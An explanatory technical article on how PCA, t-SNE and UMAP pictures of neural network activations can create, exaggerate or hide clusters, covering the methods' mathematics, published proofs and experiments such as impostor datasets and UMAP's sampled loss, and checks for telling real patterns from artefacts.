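# False patterns in PCA, t-SNE and UMAP pictures of neural network activations, and how to test for them

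## How do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn a network's activations into a picture?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before it. The list that a layer produces for one input is the input's activation at that layer. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one list for every token. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a few thousand activations form a cloud of points.

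Researchers study these clouds because, in a plain layered network, a layer's activation is the only information about the input that later layers receive. The activation must therefore contain any distinction the output depends on. If a network separates cats from dogs, the cat points and dog points should lie in different regions at some layer.

People can't see 4,096 dimensions directly, so researchers plot the activations in two dimensions, producing a 2D embedding. (This is different from a token embedding, the vector that a language model assigns to a token.) Three common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP). Readers look for clusters, loops and paths in the pictures. Some of these patterns exist in the original activations, but others are artefacts, which come from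 the method, the sampling or the preprocessing and don't reflect the structure they seem to show.

### What researchers have drawn

In an early detailed study, *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues trained small image classifiers, recorded the activations for 2,000 test images and drew them with t-SNE, coloured by class. To measure the separation, they computed, for each point, the share of its six nearest neighbours in the picture that belonged to the same class. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the raw pixels scored 89.12%. The last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights scored 83.78%, though they had expected it to do much worse. After training, the classes separated far more cleanly, and several of the points that sat among another class were digits that the network misclassified.

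*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) applied the idea on a larger scale, to one million photographs from the training data of InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each photograph, the method takes the activation at one randomly chosen position, a vector of several hundred numbers (512, for example). It uses UMAP to lay out the million vectors in a plane, divides the plane into a grid, and averages the activations in each cell. It then uses optimisation to generate an image for each cell that would produce roughly that average activation. The result looks like a map, with animal heads in one corner, lettering in another, and sand shading into water. The article notes that the map depends on which images are sampled.

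More recent pictures plot objects other than activations, such as the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) fine-tuned the small language model ALBERT to detect suicidal ideation, once on a set of Reddit posts and once on a mixture of synthetic posts and part of that set. For each version, they used a sparse autoencoder to learn 4,096 directions in the model's 768-dimensional activation space and plotted them with UMAP, so each dot is a direction rather than an activation. The version trained on the mixture had more directions that responded most to topics such as family issues than the Reddit-only version did, and these directions were often closer together.

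The study treats the map as exploratory and notes that its clusters may depend on UMAP's settings. It also reports the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the average response to posts on a topic and the average response to unrelated posts. This distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics in the table, including family issues, where it went from 0.199 to 0.466. Reporting the distance is better than showing a map alone, but a rise in it does not confirm a cluster on the map, because the distance compares two groups of texts and the map compares dictionary directions with one another.

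### PCA

PCA is the oldest of the three methods and the only one with an exact solution. Take $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$. The covariance matrix records how each pair of dimensions varies together:

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $v_1$, is the direction in which the data varies most. The eigenvector with the second-largest, $v_2$, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to $v_1$. A PCA picture plots each activation $x_i$ at the coordinates $v_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})$ and $v_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})$. The explained variance of component $k$ is $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

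PCA's projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so they are at least as far apart in the original space as in the PCA picture. Points that coincide there may differ by any amount along the thousands of directions the picture leaves out.

The share of variance that a PCA picture leaves out differs greatly between datasets, so the picture is hard to judge without its explained variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), ran PCA on 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components explained 6.6% of the variance, and the picture was a fuzzy cloud. On gene-activity data from mouse brain cells, they explained 49.1%, and the major classes of cell were clearly separated. That 49.1%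 is a share of the variance kept by an earlier reduction to 50 components, so the share of the original variance is lower.

### Why two dimensions cannot keep all distances

No method can always preserve every distance when it draws high-dimensional points in a plane. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while 11 can in ten dimensions and 4,097 can in 4,096 dimensions. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) uses the ten-dimensional example to motivate its method.

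Random points in high-dimensional space tend to be nearly equidistant. If two points are drawn independently and each has 4,096 standard Gaussian coordinates, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2. The expected squared distance is therefore $2 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$, and the distance is about $\sqrt{8{,}192} \approx 90.5$. Its standard deviation is only about 1, so nearly all pairs lie between 88 and 93 apart. In two dimensions, the average distance is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are much closer together than others. Statisticians call the high-dimensional effect distance concentration, or norm concentration.

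Among 10,000 such points there are about fifty million pairs, and the longest distance between two points is roughly an eighth longer than the shortest. If the closest two dots on paper are one unit apart, 10,000 dots take up so much room that some two of them must be more than 100 units apart. The ratio of the longest distance to the shortest is therefore about 1.1 in the data but at least 100 on paper. Whatever the method, any flat picture of these points must show differences in distance that the data lack.

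Real activations still show this effect, but less strongly than independent noise, because their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally, is often far below the number recorded. On the Wikipedia vectors, de Bodt and colleagues also tried multidimensional scaling, which aims to preserve all pairwise distances. It gave an even less useful picture than PCA. They attributed this to the distances being too similar to reproduce in the plane.

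### t-SNE

The neighbour-embedding methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place points so that near neighbours stay near, and preserve other distances only loosely.

t-SNE begins by turning distances into affinities, weights that say how near a pair is. For each point $x_i$ it centres a Gaussian bell curve there and computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

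The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives every point this value of

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. If a point's weight were spread evenly over only 30 others, its perplexity would be 30. A point in a dense region gets a narrow bell curve, and an isolated point gets a wide one. t-SNE then combines each pair's two weights, $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, into a single affinity, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

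Affinities between the dots $y_i$ on the page follow a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and its tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's. At a distance of 4, $(1+d^2)^{-1}$ is 0.06, while the Gaussian $\exp(-d^2)$ is about one ten-millionth. The heavy tail addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but multiplies the area on the page by only four, so the page has far too little room for moderately distant neighbours. With the heavy tail, a moderately small affinity in the data corresponds to a large distance on the page, so these neighbours can move outwards.

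The last step moves the dots so as to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Drawing two true neighbours far apart (large $p_{ij}$, small $q_{ij}$) adds much more to t-SNE's loss than drawing two distant points close together. As t-SNE reduces this loss, two dots attract each other when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and repel each other when $p_{ij}$ is smaller.

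t-SNE's loss has many local minima, and the original algorithm starts with the points at random positions close together, so separate runs can produce different pictures, though van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality varied little. Modern versions usually start from a more informative layout. The original experiments also used PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, to save time and suppress noise. Pictures made this way lack whatever information PCA discarded.

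### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology and category theory, but the computation is simpler than the derivation. It starts with a neighbour graph, which links each point to its $k$ nearest points in the original space. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour. Each link then gets the affinity

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

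with $\sigma_i$ set so that the $k$ affinities of a point add up to $\log_2 k$. Because the formula subtracts $\rho_i$, the nearest neighbour always has affinity 1, whether it is close by or very far off. The algorithm merges the two directions of a link by $w_{ij} = w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}w_{j\to i}$. Pairs that are not linked have affinity zero.

Among 10,000 points from the Gaussian cloud, a typical point is about 87 units from its nearest neighbour and about 88 from its fifteenth nearest. Subtracting $\rho_i$ leaves differences of less than one unit, which $\sigma_i$ then rescales to fill the usual range of affinities. The neighbour graph of pure noise therefore has strong and weak links much like those of structured data, and it does not show that the nearest neighbour was almost as far away as everything else. t-SNE's adjustable widths have a similar effect.

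To draw the graph, UMAP gives each pair of dots the affinity $v_{ij} = (1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})^{-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ follow from the min-dist setting, which controls how tightly dots may pack. The stated loss is a cross-entropy between these affinities and those in the graph. In practice, the algorithm samples links in proportion to their affinity in the graph. For each sampled link, it pulls the two ends together and pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points.

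This shortcut changes what UMAP computes. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the loss that the sampling minimises on average. The published loss gives the repulsion between two unlinked points a weight of 1. The sampled version gives it

$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the affinities of point $i$ (close to $\log_2 k$), $m$ the number of random points per pull and $n$ the number of data points. With $k=15$, $m=5$ and 100,000 activations this is about 0.0002. For a demonstration they gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, asked for a two-dimensional result and used the correct answer as the starting position. No reduction was necessary. UMAP kept the ring but squeezed its width almost to a line.

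t-SNE and UMAP are closer relatives than their derivations suggest. De Bodt and colleagues describe both as points on one spectrum of attraction and repulsion, with UMAP pulling harder and so producing more compact clusters. In neither picture do the axes mean anything, and neither carries PCA's guarantee that a wide gap on the page reflects a distance at least as wide in the data.

### How a picture can mislead

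A misleading picture of activations can go wrong in three places, and it matters which, because the checks differ.

Sometimes the method creates the pattern, as with the squeezed ring. In another case, McInnes and colleagues drew random points from inside a solid cube and found that UMAP, with few neighbours, displayed fine structure that came only from chance in the sampling. They compare this to finding constellations among the stars. t-SNE and UMAP can also exaggerate clusters, and PCA can draw curves from random or merely smooth data. The natural check is to run the same method on artificial data that lack the pattern.

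Sometimes a pattern is in the data but has a different cause from the one claimed. In Rauber and colleagues' pictures, much of the separation between digits was already in the pixels and remained in an untrained network with random weights, so anyone who saw only the trained network's picture might wrongly credit training with all of it. In the suicide-detection study, the topic posts were synthetic, the comparison posts were real Reddit posts, and the model that separated them better had been trained on synthetic posts. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect machine-written style more than topics such as family issues or financial crisis. Changing the projection method would not expose either problem, so testing for them requires a control, such as an untrained network or a better-matched comparison set.

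Viewers sometimes see meaningful patterns in random scatter, an error called pareidolia. If 100 points are dropped at random on a board of 100 squares, about 37 squares stay empty and about 8 hold three or more points, which viewers can easily mistake for real gaps and clusters. The activation atlas raises a milder form of this worry. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* traces curved paths across the map, one of which seems to follow the number of people in the frame, but warns that the paths were drawn after the fact in the projection and that their course in the original space is unknown. So many curves could be drawn on a map of that size that some would match a recognizable quality by chance.

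### The case for looking anyway

These pictures are still useful for exploration. The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory analysis, which looks through data for anything of interest, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. On exploration, he wrote that "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated." De Bodt and colleagues treat 2D embeddings as exploratory. In their own work, such pictures had revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and they list duplicated samples and wrong labels among the faults that an embedding makes obvious. A statistical test finds only what someone thought to test for. In contrast, the picture of Rauber's untrained neural network contradicted what the people who made the picture expected.

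The review is not neutral, since some of the people who wrote it, including McInnes, build these methods. It reports the opposing view, that the pictures amount to art or to reading tea leaves, and accepts that view's central point, that a visual impression can be wrong and still be hard to shake off. It also notes that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they too require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every point into a group. That is fair, but it only shows that clustering deserves more criticism.

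The defence holds for pictures as a source of hypotheses, but researchers must then test those hypotheses by other means. A test on the same activations that suggested a cluster will tend to confirm it. Biologists may need new tissue or new patients to get a new sample, but people who study neural networks can usually run the network on new inputs easily and see whether the pattern returns.

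## How can t-SNE and UMAP show clusters that are weak or absent in the data?

Both t-SNE and UMAP respond to which points are nearest to which and mostly discard how much nearer they are, so a slight difference between two groups can produce the same picture as a large one. Separate groups in a picture therefore don't establish that the data contains clearly separated clusters, although readers of t-SNE pictures usually assume they do. t-SNE does tend to draw clearly separated clusters as separate groups, and mathematicians have proved this under certain conditions.

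### What the proofs guarantee

The proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE's optimisation. During this phase the algorithm multiplies every affinity $p_{ij}$ by a constant (4 in the original version, 12 in a later one), so attraction outweighs repulsion and neighbours gather into tight clumps. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, worked out what happens to a cluster during this phase. They assume that any two points $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster $C$ satisfy

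$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,n\,|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of points in the cluster. If every point spread its weight evenly over its own cluster, each pair would have an affinity of about $1/(n|C|)$, so the condition asks for at least a tenth of an even share. With a suitable step size and exaggeration factor, the cluster's diameter on the page then shrinks exponentially, down to a limit that is small if its points have little affinity with other clusters.

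This result shows that clusters contract, but two clusters could still contract onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) ruled that out under stricter conditions in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. Within each cluster, squared distances must concentrate around some value $b$. Between two clusters, every squared distance must exceed the larger of their two values of $b$ by a factor of at least $1+\gamma\log n$, where $\gamma$ measures how loosely the distances within clusters concentrate. Every cluster is then "visible" with probability at least 0.99, which in their definition means that each dot is at least twice as far from any dot outside its cluster as from any dot inside it.

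The proof also requires the number of clusters to be far below the fifth root of the number of points. For 10,000 points the fifth root is 6.3, so a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten clusters, would not qualify. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the main conditions of both proofs on nine datasets that they considered well clustered, and none met either set. On MNIST, at the common perplexity of 30, 65% of the pairs within a cluster failed Linderman and Steinerberger's condition, as expected, since 30 effective neighbours cannot cover a cluster of several thousand digits. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed on every dataset for every $\gamma$ that Yang and colleagues tried, partly because the condition is strict. It requires $b$ to be large enough that every point has just over half its cluster within a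 squared distance of $b$, so one stray point raises $b$ for the whole cluster.

t-SNE separates the MNIST digits well all the same. The theorems therefore describe situations in which success is certain, and they explain few of the successes that researchers see in practice.

They also give little help in inferring the data's structure from a picture. Linderman and Steinerberger state that, with suitable settings, $k$ clusters in the picture imply exactly $k$ clusters in the data, but this applies to data already known to be clustered. Someone looking at a picture of activations is usually trying to find out whether they are clustered at all.

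Even the positive guarantee for t-SNE covers clusters that most people would call weak. For two round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, Arora and colleagues assume a gap between the centres that grows as $d^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The typical distance of a point from its own centre grows much faster, as $d^{1/2}$. With this gap, t-SNE still draws two clean groups when $d$ is very large, even though two points from different clusters are barely further apart than two points from the same cluster.

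### A change in the data that leaves the picture the same

The reason lies in t-SNE's affinity formula. Write $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance $\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$, and add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance of every pair of points. The weight that point $i$ gives to point $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

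The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels for every width $\sigma_i$. The search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity therefore ends at the same value. All the affinities are unchanged, and t-SNE's loss uses nothing else from the data, so both runs produce the same picture if they start from the same layout. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also has no effect, because the widths scale by the same constant.

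As an example of how much this can hide, suppose two large clusters have squared distances of 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different clusters, and 99 is then added to every squared distance. A point's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster.

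| | Original data | After adding 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 100 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 4 | 103 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between clusters | 2 | 10.15 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| t-SNE affinities | $p_{ij}$ | the same $p_{ij}$ |

In the original data, the other cluster is twice as far from a point as the point's own cluster is. After the shift, it is only 1.5% further away than the point's own cluster, but the picture is identical.

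Such data can exist in a space with enough dimensions. We can construct it by giving each point an extra axis of its own and moving the point a distance of $\sqrt{C/2}$, here about 7, along it. Any two points then differ along two extra axes, which together add $C$ to their squared distance. The centres of the two clusters stay about 1.7 apart, but this added variation, which is unrelated to the clusters, raises a point's typical distance from its own centre from 0.7 to 7.1.

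### Impostor datasets

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that the strength of a clustering cannot always be inferred from a t-SNE picture. For any dataset whose chosen clusters have silhouette score $S$, and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset, called an impostor, whose silhouette score is $\epsilon S$ and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible results at every perplexity. Even a picture with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero.

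To make an impostor, they compute all the squared distances between points, scale them down so that the largest equals a small number $\epsilon$, and add 1 to each. Every squared distance between two points now lies between 1 and $1+\epsilon$. They then use classical multidimensional scaling to construct points with these new distances.

They applied the recipe to gene-activity measurements from 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The original table of distances has distinct blocks where cells of one type are close together, while the impostor's table is almost uniform. Yet the two t-SNE pictures are nearly indistinguishable and show the same well-separated clusters. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, a common precaution, breaks the exact equality because PCA discards some of the extra dimensions. But in their test of this precaution on 1,000 points from two Gaussian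 clusters, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar pictures.

Whether the picture of the impostor is misleading depends on what a reader concludes from it. The recipe preserves the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours in the impostor as in the original. A reader would therefore be right about both datasets in concluding that cells of one type are nearer to one another than to other cells. But the conclusion that the types lie far apart compared with the variation inside each type is correct only for the original. This distinction matters for neural networks because people often treat the two conclusions as interchangeable when they describe activations. The claim "The layer distinguishes legal texts from medical texts" requires only a consistent difference, however small. "The layer's activations fall into separate legal and medical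 groups" is a claim about the size of the gap, which a t-SNE picture alone cannot support.

The theorem proves that impostors exist, but not how often real data resembles one. An exact impostor of $n$ points spans $n-1$ dimensions, since each added point needs a new direction in which to differ from the others. The blood-cell impostor needs 2,637 dimensions, while the original data has 50. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers can therefore contain an exact impostor of 1,000 activations, but not one of 10,000. Activations with a low intrinsic dimension are far from being exact impostors. The risk of exaggerated clusters is greatest when a researcher plots a few hundred or a few thousand activations from a wide layer, and most of the variation in those activations is unrelated to the groups in question.

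A second theorem by Bergam and colleagues shows that tiny changes in the distances between points can greatly change a t-SNE picture. For any two pictures that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points, however different, and any percentage, however small, there are two datasets that give these pictures and whose squared distances differ by less than that percentage. Both datasets lie close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. To demonstrate the instability, they took 200 points in a regular simplex and changed the squared distances by about 1%. t-SNE drew strikingly different shapes depending on the change. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

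But they designed these alterations to produce particular pictures, and chance rarely produces such pictures. High-dimensional random noise is also close to a simplex, yet t-SNE usually draws it as a featureless cloud at ordinary settings. The instability result is best read as a warning about small systematic differences. If two batches of prompts differ by a trailing space or a slightly different template, and this shifts the activations slightly but consistently, t-SNE can draw two separate clusters, and the gap between them does not show how small the difference is.

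### Why ignoring the shift can be useful

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that shift invariance can also help by filtering out high-dimensional noise that would otherwise hide real clusters. In the earlier example, squared distances were 1 within clusters and 4 between them. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions and each coordinate carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds about $2\times4{,}096\times0.05^2\approx20.5$ to the squared distance between any two points, varying by only about half a unit from pair to pair. Squared distances become roughly 21.5 within clusters and 24.5 between them, and the silhouette score drops from 0.5 to about 0.06.

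The underlying groups have not changed, and a score of 0.06 describes them poorly. The noise has acted almost exactly like a constant shift, so t-SNE removes most of its effect and the two groups remain visible. Bergam and colleagues show this with samples from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rises, the distances become more alike, but the t-SNE pictures still show the same two clusters.

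Too much noise weakens the filtering. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would add about 328 to each squared distance, give or take 7. That variation is larger than the gap of 3 between the clusters, so many points would have nearest neighbours from the wrong cluster.

This reply answers the claim that t-SNE invents the clusters in an impostor, since the groups are in the data. But the plot still doesn't show how large the separation is in the original data. A researcher who sees two separate clusters can't tell from the plot whether the difference between them accounts for most of the variation in a layer or a very small part of it. Anyone with the activations can easily find out by computing the original distances.

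### What UMAP ignores

UMAP's affinities depend on $d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i$, the distance to a neighbour minus the distance to the nearest neighbour. If every distance grows by a constant $c$, then $\rho_i$ also grows by $c$, so the difference and the widths $\sigma_i$ stay the same. UMAP's weighted neighbour graph is therefore unchanged when a constant is added to all distances, whereas t-SNE's affinities are unchanged when it is added to all squared distances.

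Adding a constant to the squared distances changes UMAP's affinities only slightly. Suppose a point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3. UMAP subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance from each, which gives differences of 0, 1 and 2. After 99 is added to the squares, the distances are 10, 10.15 and 10.39, and the differences are 0, 0.15 and 0.39. The width $\sigma_i$ shrinks to compensate for the smaller scale, but the third neighbour's difference is now 2.6 times the second's, up from 2 times. The order of the neighbours is unchanged, so the graph contains the same links with somewhat different strengths.

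Those strengths turn out to have little influence on the picture. Damrich and Hamprecht, whose analysis of UMAP's sampling showed that it gives repulsion far less weight than the published loss does, also worked out which affinity each pair of dots should reach on the page for the sampled loss to be as low as possible. If $w_{ij}$ is the affinity of a pair in the graph and $r$ the weight of its repulsion, the target is

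$$v_{ij}^{*}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+r}$$

For unlinked pairs, $w_{ij}=0$ and the target is 0. For linked pairs, $r$ is usually so small that the target is close to 1, however weak the link. On gene-activity data from embryos of the roundworm *C. elegans*, $r$ is at most 0.0043. At that value, the target is 0.96 for a weak link ($w_{ij}=0.1$) and 0.996 for a full-strength link ($w_{ij}=1$).

To confirm that the link strengths hardly matter, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted them on the roundworm data, giving each cell's nearest neighbour the weakest link and its thirtieth neighbour the strongest. The resulting UMAP picture was similar to the normal one and, in their judgement, arguably better.

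When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood-cell data and its impostor, the clusters looked much the same in both pictures, but their positions differed. The clusters looked alike because each point has the same neighbours in the impostor as in the original, and UMAP's picture depends mostly on which points are linked.

It also explains why UMAP's clusters look so compact. UMAP pulls every linked pair toward nearly the same point, even pairs that are only loosely similar, so a densely linked group contracts and the space around it grows. In the roundworm data, seam cells spread in two directions in a PCA picture but shrink almost to a line in UMAP's. Someone who saw only the UMAP picture could conclude that these cells vary along a single path. If few points lie in a gradual transition between two groups, the same contraction can turn the groups into two dense islands with a thin bridge.

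Restoring the published balance between attraction and repulsion would not fix this. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated the published loss for different layouts of the flat ring of 1,000 points that UMAP had squeezed nearly to a line. The loss was about 70,000 for UMAP's result and 136,000 for the correct ring, but lowest, at 63,000, for a layout with all the dots far apart. In a large dataset nearly all pairs are unlinked, so full repulsion between them would overwhelm the attraction along the links. Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that UMAP works as well as it does because the sampling keeps total attraction and total repulsion roughly equal. This balance also seems to tighten clusters somewhat.

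### Clusters from pure noise

In the impostor datasets, the groups are real but weak. t-SNE can also show groups in data that has none if the perplexity is low enough. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) sampled 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions and plotted them with t-SNE at several perplexities. The plot showed what they call "dramatic clusters" at a perplexity of 2 and an even cloud at a perplexity of 30.

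In 100 dimensions the distances between points are nearly equal, so no point has neighbours that are much nearer than the rest. With a perplexity of 2, t-SNE still narrows the bell curve around each point until a handful of others, slightly nearer by chance, get nearly all the weight. The resulting affinities link the points into many small groups, with almost no affinity between groups. t-SNE then pulls each group together and pushes the groups apart. UMAP can do the same when the user asks for very few neighbours, as McInnes and colleagues found with random points from a solid cube.

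A perplexity of 2 is below the usual range of 5 to 50, so a reader who knows the setting can discount the clumps. Readers are more easily misled when a researcher tries many settings and publishes the picture with the clearest clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues point out that someone tuning perplexity to bring out structure would think they had "hit the jackpot" with the picture made from noise. A caption that gives only the final perplexity doesn't show how many other pictures the researcher rejected.

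Low perplexity can also break a single connected shape into pieces. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions, and ran t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs gave an unbroken circle, and three showed breaks that the knot does not have. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same shape. Random starting positions can also cause such breaks. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard version of t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line. The line came out tangled because parts of it had contracted in the wrong order at the start and could no longer pass through one another. Much stronger early exaggeration put the line in the right order. UMAP's documentation, as quoted by Bashir in *how to lie with embeddings*, warns that UMAP can also create "false tears in clusters".

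If a network's activations represent a quantity such as text length along a continuous curve, a false tear in the picture can easily mislead readers into thinking that the network sorts texts into two groups, short and long.

t-SNE can also distort the size and spacing of clusters that do exist. Wattenberg and colleagues found that it drew two Gaussian clusters at about the same size even when one was ten times as spread out as the other. This happens because the widths $\sigma_i$ adapt to local density, which expands tight clusters and shrinks loose ones. The researchers also placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity they tried showed the difference properly. The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot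 is therefore not evidence that a network represents one topic with more variety than another, and the spacing between clusters is weak evidence about which topics it treats as similar.

### Outliers that join a cluster

t-SNE can also make a cluster look more complete than it is, by placing distant points in or beside it. In the data, an isolated point may be thousands of times further from the rest than they are from one another. Its weights $p_{j|i}$ must still add up to 1, so it has a guaranteed minimum of affinity with other points, however far away they are. On the page, the affinity between two dots falls as they move apart. If the isolated point's dot were too far out, its affinities on the page would be smaller than those in the data, and attraction would draw it back in.

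Bergam and colleagues derived a bound from this argument. They measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the widest empty strip separating it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). This number can be arbitrarily large in the data, but in a finished t-SNE picture of many points it cannot exceed about 3.27, for any input and any perplexity.

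The bound allows larger values than those seen in experiments, where t-SNE seldom gave an outlier a value above 0.2 and sometimes placed it in the middle of the other points. One test used 5,050 financial transactions, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest. PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the others. UMAP also suppressed outliers, tending to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often left them at the edge.

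Unusual activations, such as those from corrupted inputs or a rare behaviour, may therefore not stand apart in a t-SNE or UMAP picture. PCA is better suited to finding them when they are extreme enough to affect the variance.

### Clusters that disappear

t-SNE can also hide real clusters, so a shapeless picture does not prove that the data has none. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When the researchers added one more point at the mean of all the others, the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE picture, while the PCA picture barely changed. The effect persisted in datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

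One point has so much influence because the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is empty. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points from the same cluster are about $\sqrt{4{,}000}\approx63$ units apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{2{,}000}\approx45$ units from its cluster's centre. If the two clusters are not too far apart, a point placed midway between them is therefore the nearest neighbour of every other point by a wide margin. At a perplexity of 30, the affinity formula gives that point about half of every other point's weight. To keep the perplexity at 30, the algorithm must widen the bell curves and spread the other half over hundreds of points, so the small difference between the two clusters has much less effect. The picture becomes a single blob because all the other points are tied to the same central point.

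Bergam and colleagues also proved a version of this result. They built one dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and another with a score of 0.42, and showed that adding a single point to each makes them indistinguishable to t-SNE. The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, where all of each point's weight goes to its nearest neighbour. For ordinary perplexities, the evidence is experimental.

In one of these, Bergam and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten randomly chosen articles. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE picture, measured against their true topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop, because t-SNE placed them within the existing arrangement.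 In their tests on Gaussian clusters, UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but several added points could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

The added points were chosen to distort the layout, and a typical collection of texts may contain nothing like them. But averages do occur in interpretability work, and a researcher who plots a dataset's mean activation as a reference point alongside the individual activations is adding the same kind of point. It is safer to compute the layout without the mean.

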